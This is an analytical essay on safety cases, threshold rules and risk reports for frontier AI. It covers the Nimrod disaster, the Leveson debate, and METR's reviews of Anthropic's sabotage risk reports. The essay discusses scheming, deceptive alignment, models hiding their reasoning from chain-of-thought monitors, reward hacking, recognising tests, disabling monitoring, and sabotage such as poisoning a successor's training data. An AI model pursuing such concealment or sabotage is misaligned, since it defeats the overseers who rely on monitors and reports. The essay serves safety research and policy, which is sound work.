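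| Cost to regulators | Rules are expensive to write and update but cheap to enforce | Each review is expensive, but setting up may be cheaper | Unclear |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI better, at least for deciding whether a release poses unacceptable risk. The technology changes quickly, most of the expertise is inside the companies, and the few developers concerned have the resources to do the work. Regulators could make up for some of the lost transparency by publishing guidance on how they review safety cases and by explaining their decisions.

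The arguments for rules matter most to people who don't trust the developers. If they suspect a company of looking for excuses, they will value an objective check more than the freedom to choose methods. Making the company responsible for identifying adequate practices uses its expertise, but it also puts the party with the most to gain from a release in charge of the reasoning. Buhl and colleagues say it is unclear whether rules or safety cases are easier to game when a company wants to avoid the regulator's aims.

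Rules can be gamed. Under a hypothetical rule, a company must add safeguards if a model correctly answers at least 50 of 100 dangerous questions on a test. A model that can answer 53 per cent of such questions over the long run still has about a 24 per cent chance of scoring below 50 on a single test. If the company tests it three times with fresh questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below the threshold rises to about 56 per cent (1 − 0.76<sup>3</sup>). A well-written rule would fix the number of tests in advance and add a safety margin, but its writers would have to anticipate the trick.

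Most existing thresholds also lack an important advantage of the rules in the table. The companies wrote these thresholds, interpret them and can change them, so no outside authority makes sure that every company applies them consistently.

### The judgement that a threshold requires

A threshold may look simple because its authors have settled the difficult questions elsewhere, but someone still has to justify where it lies.

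Companies define their thresholds in different ways. METR reports that xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on scores in standard tests. These scores are easy to check, but a company needs an argument that connects them to real danger. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because, it says, this leaves useful flexibility while the science is immature. A description can be closer to the danger, but people have to judge whether a model fits it. OpenAI's threshold for biology, for example, refers to "meaningful" help for novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and "meaningful" leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Fixing the year is sensible, because if each model were compared only with the last one, a series of small improvements might never count as dangerous.

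When a model crosses a threshold, its developer learns that stronger safeguards are due, but not whether the safeguards it has are strong enough. OpenAI was in this position after it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. An if-then rule can avoid the problem by naming the exact safeguards, but only if people already know what would be enough. Karnofsky now thinks that specific lists of safeguards make most sense for risks that people understand fairly well, such as those covered by ASL-3. For more dangerous abilities, he favours letting developers make a case that the risk is low, under a system inspired by American drug regulation.

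Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. The Free Press Journal reports that much of the document dated from 2023. Defenders of thresholds can reply that revision is healthy, and the practices OpenAI announced at the time were stricter than before. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. But a company has the most to gain from loosening its thresholds when its models are crossing them, and a threshold set years earlier offers little protection if the company loosens it at that point.

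### Thresholds that trigger a safety case

Many of these objections are weaker if thresholds and safety cases do different jobs. A threshold determines when the developer must write a safety case, which has to show that the safeguards are adequate. Google DeepMind, for example, has committed to writing a safety case at each critical capability level. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a similar requirement from Anthropic's 2025 policy for "an affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

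Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases for the most advanced models, learn from them which practices work, and turn those practices into rules for later models of similar ability. Developers would then need new arguments only for risks that nobody yet understands well.

OpenAI proposed a version of this arrangement for the whole industry on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the requirements for the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI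 argues that common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals.

The proposal needs a measure that every company can use. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *N* is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave the *i*th one before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

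As things stand, a perplexity threshold would be neither comparable between companies nor easy to check. Perplexity is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into fragments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from internal code.

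People who accept the combined approach can still disagree about what should trigger the duty to write a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model advances from research to use by employees, and again before release. With these triggers, a developer has to examine a model even if capability tests have underestimated it. These triggers also create more paperwork for models that may pose little danger. Buhl and colleagues instead recommend safety cases mainly for the highest-risk systems.

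They can also disagree about who should be able to reject the argument. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's September guidelines require a colleague to write a dissenting report on each safety case and give every senior reviewer a veto. These reviewers all work for OpenAI. The guidelines also contain a simple if-then rule that pauses training automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. According to InfoCom, the November proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

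The combined approach also does not remove the pressure that Karnofsky described. If a developer cannot release a model without a successful safety case, its staff have a strong reason to judge the case successful, just as they had a reason to judge models to be below the threshold. Karnofsky prefers risk reports, which describe the level of risk whatever it is, because he expects people to be more honest when an unwelcome conclusion does not force the company to stop. But a report with no consequences does not oblige the company to delay a dangerous model.

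## The view that safety cases give false assurance

Engineers in other industries felt pressure to judge safety cases successful long before AI companies did. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, advised the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, at a time when many people were suggesting that the United States adopt safety cases. She studied the method and argued against it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe.

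Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe already know what they are supposed to find. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect (thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*). Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

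Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe procedures based on past accidents. In a later message, Leveson reasoned that a company following a required process does not choose what to tell the regulator, so it cannot leave out unwelcome evidence. Leveson had cited civil aviation as an industry with an excellent record under prescriptive rules, and another engineer on the list, Peter Ladkin, asked why the people who assess civil aircraft did not then suffer badly from confirmation bias. This is a good question because assessors still have to judge whether a design satisfies a rule. Rules leave less room for bias but do not remove it, as Karnofsky found when Anthropic had to decide whether its models had crossed a threshold.

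### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Critics of safety cases usually cite the loss of the RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling from a tanker aircraft. They declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board.

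Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review, published in 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes its findings. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Design decisions from the 1960s onwards had made such a fire possible. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused concern because people had got used to them. By the early 2000s, the RAF was flying these ageing aircraft more often while the Ministry of Defence dealt with budget cuts and a reorganisation.

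The Nimrod also had a safety case, which pronounced it safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a team from the ministry, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the review's verdict that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave singles out four faults:

- The ministry left the work entirely to the manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds.
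- The air and ground crews at the fleet's base took no part in it, and very few of them knew that it existed.
- Officials accepted it as complete during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.
- It left 40 per cent of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not deal with the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes.

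The fire resulted from a design fault decades older than the safety case. Haddon-Cave argues that the safety case wasted the best opportunity to find the fault, and that documents of this kind had lulled people into a false sense of security. Nobody can know whether the RAF would have found the fault without a safety case, but a ministry has less reason to keep looking for faults once it holds a document declaring its aircraft safe.

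Peter Wilkinson, who regulated oil and gas platforms in the North Sea from 1991 to 2001, thinks Leveson relied too heavily on this one disaster. His *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls the Nimrod case a seriously flawed example of the method. Yet Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Outside consultants wrote many of them, sometimes without having seen the type of aircraft. The documents gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were designed to be. The earlier public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases. One witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

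### Reform and independent challenge

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but make them much shorter, give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role, and stop leaving the work to industry. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind everyone that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Researchers at the University of York had similarly suggested that the top claim should be "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe", and that the author should list what still needs fixing.

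The government's reforms went beyond the documents. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, announced a new military aviation authority and changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness and dealt with industry. The government did not take up every recommendation. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

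Haddon-Cave's advice on who should write a safety case is hard to apply to AI. He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write it, because they knew how people used the aircraft and the manufacturer had an interest in its conclusion. An AI developer usually both makes the model and runs it for customers, so the people who know how it is used also have an interest in the conclusion.

One way to counter that interest is to require authors to record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt each claim. They then have to spend some time looking for evidence against their own conclusion. A reviewer of the Nimrod safety case, for example, could have cited the history of leaks against a claim that fuel could not reach the hot pipes. But that safety case had already left many risks open, and officials accepted it anyway. Recording a doubt helps only if someone with the authority to withhold approval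 does so until the author resolves it.

Wilkinson says that regulators in Britain and Australia challenge offshore safety cases rigorously for this reason, and he thinks Leveson pays too little attention to their role. Leveson doubts that the United States could afford such regulators. In Norway, about 100 officials with postgraduate training or the equivalent oversaw 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for some 3,500. Leveson also describes a European regulator who accepted companies' estimates of risk because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. She asked how he could know that the estimates were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

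A shortage of expertise would probably be a bigger problem for a frontier AI regulator than a shortage of staff, because there are few developers to oversee and they employ most of the specialists.

How much an approved safety case should reassure anyone depends on how often reviewers approve bad ones. Let *s* be the probability that a system is safe before the review, *a* the probability that reviewers approve a safe system, and *b* the probability that they approve an unsafe one. Then

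P(safe | approved) = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

In an invented example, *s* is 90 per cent and *a* is 95 per cent. If reviewers approve 10 per cent of unsafe systems, approval raises the probability of safety from 90 to about 99 per cent. If they approve 80 per cent of unsafe systems, it rises only to about 91 per cent. An executive who takes approval as proof of safety would be badly misled in the second situation, even though the document might look the same in both.

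In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander call safety work "probatively blind" when it provides assurance without justifying it. They find such work both in accidents examined afterwards and in everyday practice. In an earlier reply to Leveson, Andrew Rae proposed experiments that could show how large the problem is. Researchers could measure which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how much worse they do when they have been led to expect a safe system. Such results would help considerably in judging whether to trust the review of an AI safety case.

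### Evidence from other industries

Leveson also complains that advocates have not shown that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are leading supporters of the method, also call the evidence for its value weak in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). All three worked at the University of York, where much of the modern method began, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Their paper reviews earlier research and proposes new studies, but contains no new data on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

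The main earlier investigation that Habli and colleagues discuss is a 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill on assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The three reviewed the literature, interviewed people who used the method and extracted seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, improve the allocation of responsibility and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues value the report as a starting point but consider the seven claims too broad to test easily. The evidence behind the claims is also limited, because the interviews recorded what practitioners believed about their own work and the literature contained very little systematic empirical research.

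Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases successfully. Habli and colleagues regard these accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes, since the systems and reporting methods differ too much to compare. Most safety activities also lack good evidence, so they do not conclude that safety cases have no value. They think the important question is whether a company would do better to spend the same money and effort on something else, such as following detailed technical standards.

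Comparing accident rates does not settle the matter. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites start in the late 1990s, some years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they cannot show what difference safety cases made. Leveson later warned against comparing countries. Britain had unusually good workplace safety for at least a century before it adopted safety cases, she said, and technology and politics also affect accident rates.

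Disasters are also too rare to show clearly whether safety cases work. Suppose that an industry has one major disaster every 10 years on average, and that safety cases would halve the rate. Over 20 years, a regulator would expect two disasters without safety cases and one with them. But if disasters occur independently, the industry would have about a 14 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for those 20 years even if safety cases did nothing (e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 0.14). A single disaster, or a few decades without one, is therefore only weak evidence for or against safety cases.

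Researchers can learn somewhat more by studying what companies do differently. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before preparing a safety case. Opinions were mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies questioned the cost. The review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry thought than of how many accidents the rules prevented.

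Habli and colleagues outline a more informative study, which would compare three ways of justifying the safety of aircraft software: a safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to find out whether engineers came to understand the hazards better, then count safety incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues think case studies of real projects are more practical, because companies are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work several times.

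Habli and colleagues suggest that the results might depend on how unfamiliar the system is. A clearer argument might make very little difference for ordinary wheel-braking software but reduce incidents for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along the ground. If this is right, frontier AI should be among the technologies that benefit most, but it remains a hypothesis. They add that too much mathematical formality could make such an argument less useful by hiding the uncertainties that are hardest to formalise.

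### Whether AI companies could make a strong case in time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within about four years. To make one, a company would need security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing its model, and it would need to deal with scheming, which means a model secretly working against its developers. Greenblatt doubted that companies could do enough about either in that time. He also thought that a company that could not make the case was unlikely to slow down on its own, and that the government was unlikely to intervene quickly enough.

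If Greenblatt is right, requiring safety cases could produce the false assurance that Leveson fears. A company that could not honestly make a strong case, and did not intend to stop, would be tempted to make a weak one and call it adequate. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause fits his prediction about slowing down, though this is evidence from only one company.

Greenblatt worries that some researchers are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were good, but would change nobody's plans if the results were bad. He would rather they produced evidence of danger that other people could easily understand. He also favours risk reports, partly because he thinks that trying to write a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. Buck Shlegeris, another researcher, thinks the field focuses far too much on scenarios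 in which companies are willing to accept costly safety measures.

Joshua Clymer, who helped to write two of the papers on AI safety cases discussed above, found that the exercise improved his thinking. He gave an example to a writer who had asked several researchers about the method. A model might very rarely become hostile to people and then share the argument that persuaded it with other copies of itself. Tests could easily miss something so rare. One remedy is to use a varied set of models that are unlikely to share the same fault, and Clymer says he was thinking about it only because he was considering how to make a comprehensive safety case. This is one researcher's experience, but it answers Greenblatt directly, because trying to argue for safety drew Clymer's attention to a danger.

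Clymer thinks companies could already make strong safety cases about misuse, although publishing them is more work than it is worth. He does not expect high assurance about AI systems far more capable than people for at least five years, but he believes developers could become more than 90 per cent confident after a couple of years of careful research. They would begin with a system that had behaved well in tests, establish that it was not faking its good behaviour, and rely on it to help build and check a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next system.

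Small doubts add up along this chain, as they do across the claims in a safety case. If each of ten steps had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 90 per cent of the time. Nobody has yet shown how to reach 99 per cent for a single step.

One anonymous expert thought that safety cases should probably be a priority, because developers want to release models that may be unsafe and ought to explain why they consider them safe enough. The expert also wanted each claim to have a confidence level, but admitted that the right level would be hard to determine. Clymer nevertheless agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are the better choice in the near term. Safety cases take more work and restrict AI development more, which makes them harder to win political support for, particularly in the United States.

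### What assurance engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's complaint about researchers' thinking describes bad practice, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In their view, building a good safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, much as Greenblatt recommends. They also fault Bowen and colleagues for taking British military standards to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling argument. The Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until it retires the equipment.

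This is a fair account of what a safety case should be, but it does not rebut Greenblatt's prediction that companies will be unable to make strong ones in time and will go ahead anyway.

Feakins and colleagues also question how other AI researchers justify safety cases. Papers on AI safety cases often point to the method's use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, but that justification no longer applies if AI researchers adopt the name without the techniques. Habli co-wrote both this paper and the one that found the evidence from those industries weak. Together, the two papers leave less support for AI safety cases than researchers might expect, because the method's record in other industries is uncertain and AI researchers may not be copying the practices that produced it.

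They want AI developers to begin with the risk management that normally comes before the argument. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The steps below follow their example of a model that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

| Step | Usual practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Find potential sources of harm and the events they could cause | The model has learned about dangerous materials from its training data |
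| Eliminate it if possible | Change the design to remove the source | The data are too extensive to remove all of this knowledge |
| Reduce the risk | Make harm less likely or less severe | Train the model with human feedback, then add further training that lowers the chance of a harmful answer |
| Decide about the remaining risk | A named "risk owner" accepts it or pays for more protection | The risk owner accepts that training on human feedback may make the model more inclined to flatter users |
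| Keep a record | A hazard log tracks each hazard and the action taken | Published tests and system cards already supply part of such a record |

Feakins and colleagues' example explains the procedure but leaves out the hardest part, which is estimating how often the model would still help someone make a weapon after all this training. A risk owner could hardly make a sensible decision without such an estimate.

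They also ask where one hazard ends and another begins. If a model has learned a slightly wrong goal, does that count as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or as soon as it could harm one person? AI researchers have mostly concentrated on catastrophes, while safety engineers would usually include smaller physical harms and, increasingly, some psychological ones. Industries such as car manufacturing have agreed on standards to guide this choice, but frontier AI has no comparable standards.

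The possibility of human extinction causes a further difficulty because, if its severity is effectively infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues propose the British principle that a company must reduce risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the principle does not solve the problem unless someone first assigns extinction a finite severity.

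Other criticisms concern particular papers. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, for instance, claims that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and gives evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim. Hilton and colleagues suggest a separate safety case for the first stage of training, which could hide how one stage affects another. They also imply that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, because a powerful model that nobody fully understands needs a careful organisation around it. None of the AI safety case research they list had undergone formal peer review, which they attribute to how fast the field works.

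### A case study with two hazards

Feakins and colleagues give an example in goal structuring notation, in which the top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two of the many events that could make the claim false. One is that the model helps people use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers intend during training and testing but has a different goal that it pursues later.

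Buhl and colleagues' sketch and the cyber template divide their main claims by dangerous ability or by kind of attack. Feakins and colleagues divide the control of each event by stage, with separate claims about development, deployment and the period after release. For the weapons hazard, a developer would have to explain what it did about dangerous information in the training data, as well as report how the model performed in tests. It would then have to show that its monitoring still worked once people were using the model.

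This structure is clearly useful against deceptive alignment. A model that is hiding its real goal might pass every test before release, and a safety case that depends on those tests would then be unsound. Evidence from training and from later monitoring gives the developer other chances to notice the problem. The structure would give little protection against a model that could also deceive the monitors.

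The diagram also marks where the author needs to state their confidence in a claim and which parts still need evidence. The evidence it cites is published research on AI safety in general, because Feakins and colleagues were illustrating a method rather than assessing a particular model. Research showing that filtering training data reduced one model's knowledge of weapons does not establish that another developer's filter worked. A company using this structure would have to replace each of those papers with results from its own model.

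## What developers' own safety arguments have shown

In October 2025 Anthropic published a safety argument about one of its own models, a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4, which customers were already using, would sabotage people's work. The company issued longer reports in 2026. OpenAI introduced safety cases for training after a series of security incidents. The record is short, but it offers some evidence on whether written arguments expose problems that tests miss.

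### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's 2025 policy required an "affirmative case" about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The requirement applied only once a model crossed a threshold that none had yet reached. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for meeting it. They wanted to find gaps in the company's existing safety strategy and try out internal and external review. They knew of no other frontier developer that had prepared a complete case of this kind.

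The top claim of the Opus 4 risk report is that the model's risk of sabotage is "very low, but not completely negligible". The report defines sabotage as misaligned actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It is called a "risk report" because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk meets a level fixed in advance. It therefore lacks one component of a safety case, an objective that defines "safe enough".

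Three general claims support the conclusion. The table lists them alongside the main objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | A main objection from METR | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work | Very expensive software built around the model might make it reliable at many hour-long programming tasks | Agrees |
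| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to | Simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in what the model writes | Mostly agrees |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across conversations | The model might recognise tests without giving any sign of it | Mostly agrees |

Bowman and colleagues did not think these claims were enough on their own, so they also examined nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to use, poison a successor's training data, or distort decisions in a major government. For each one, they estimated the strength of the factors that reduce the risk.

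Besides capability tests, Anthropic cited audits of the model's behaviour, observations of its models in use, similarities to earlier models, and its own safeguards. It also cited trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can see whether auditors find it.

### What METR could see

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, a parallel review by an internal team of critics, samples from earlier assessments of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind its own decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR could ask staff questions and speak to Apollo Research, another organisation that had tested an early version of the model. Anthropic checked METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement but made no changes.

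METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its own conclusion to depend on. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for instance, that no training had silently reduced a relevant ability, that METR knew about any innovation that made the model much more capable, and that nothing had made the model's written reasoning look misleadingly innocent.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR had unusually good access to the argument, but it still had to take Anthropic's word for several important facts. For example, it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown.

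Anthropic redacted details from the public report about how it trains its models and filters their data, how its model generations differ, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR thought these small redactions were justified and confirmed that the public version accurately showed where they were. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a short description of the redacted evidence on how Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

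### What the review changed

The most important correction concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

In its first answer to the checklist, Anthropic said it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the issue. Bowman and colleagues say the drafting and reviews also supported changes in training intended to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

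An invented example shows why this fact matters. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is hiding bad intentions, and that a harmless model always leaves a clean chain of thought. The reviewer then sees a clean record. By Bayes' rule,

P(hiding | clean) = 0.02*h* / (0.02*h* + 0.98)

where *h* is the probability that a model with hidden intentions would also leave a clean record. If *h* is 10 per cent, the reviewer's suspicion falls to about 0.2 per cent. If training has taught the model to conceal its intentions and *h* is 90 per cent, it falls only to about 1.8 per cent. The monitor reports the same result both times. Only someone who asks how the developer trained the model can tell how much that result is worth.

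This is good evidence that questioning a developer's assumptions can expose an error that its tests would miss. It is weaker evidence for safety cases in particular, because outside reviewers can ask such questions about ordinary evaluations too. METR used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The written argument mainly helped METR see which conclusions depended on the answer.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Two of the significant issues concern reasoning that the model does not write down. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, and that reinforcement learning might teach it to recognise tests without writing that it had. The third concerns sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data. METR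 thought current models might be capable of these actions if a company took no precautions, and Anthropic did not explain how it had judged their difficulty.

METR also questioned how much the model organism trials showed. The auditors had caught flaws that were broad, common and easy to trigger, so their success was weak evidence that they would catch a rare or subtle one.

Another dispute concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the hacks it caught. Mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as hacks in its code. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was not learning to hide its hacking, because it expected mentions to fall faster if the model were. METR did not think Anthropic had justified that expectation. Both accepted the measurements but disagreed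 about whether they supported the claim, an inference that readers would have had to make themselves from a list of results.

None of this changed the main conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and Anthropic's internal reviewers also endorsed the estimate. Opus 4 was already on the market and no release depended on the outcome, so the pilot cannot show how Anthropic would have responded to an unfavorable one.

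### The reports of 2026

METR was more critical the following year. It reviewed Anthropic's 11 February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

METR then examined part of a wider risk report that Anthropic had also issued in February. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked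 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

Neither objection shows that the risk was high, but both are serious, and both came from reading the argument, not from running another test. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published separate reviews of the original and the anticipated new version. It advised readers to use the review of the original, which is sensible because it shows them what the company got wrong before it had outside help.

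METR also published its verdict late, on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model to which neither the argument nor the review applied. In a separate report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had considered how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

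Anthropic published its latest full risk report in August 2026. The report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it is 186 pages long and discloses an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The positions and weaknesses described below come from two accounts of the report, one by the blog ai.rud.is (2026) and the other in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

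| Risk | Anthropic's position in August 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The risk is "low", where Anthropic had earlier called it "very low" | Monitoring does not cover all use of AI agents, and there are simple ways to disable it |
| Automated research | AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast | The clearest evaluations have saturated, so they no longer register improvements |
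| Chemical and biological weapons | Models may give relevant attackers significant help, but cannot "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Anthropic changed the threshold, which used to refer to models that could "significantly help" attackers |

Anthropic would have found it hard to argue that models offering "significant uplift" were below the old threshold of significant help. There may be good reasons for the new wording, since a threshold that every leading model crosses no longer separates the more dangerous ones. But part of the reassurance in the August report comes from the new definition, which matters for any comparison with earlier reports.

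Anthropic's account of its monitoring is more specific. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text that models process in agent software passes through one of the monitors at some point. A further stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read the remaining records, about 50 a week. If, for illustration, a model misbehaved in five separate tasks and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being monitored, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that at least one was (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>). The monitor would still have to recognise the misbehaviour. The calculation also fails if the model can tell which tasks Anthropic monitors or can turn the monitor off, so the admission that monitoring is easy to disable is important. Anthropic describes those weaknesses only in the unredacted version, partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

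The report also disclosed a failure that no test of a safeguard's strength would have found. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, and ai.rud.is describes a gap in classifier coverage that lasted eleven months. Even a classifier that withstands thousands of red-teaming attempts offers no protection for conversations that never pass through it. Clymer and colleagues' example includes the claim that the safeguards will remain in place, and anyone defending that claim would have to check where the classifiers were running. It is unclear whether writing the report led Anthropic to find the gap.

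Developers also justify new models by comparing them with earlier ones. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The August report then rated misalignment risk as "low". The two ratings may cover different models and uses, so they do not necessarily conflict. If Anthropic concluded that it had underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it would also have to reconsider every release it had justified by comparison with that model.

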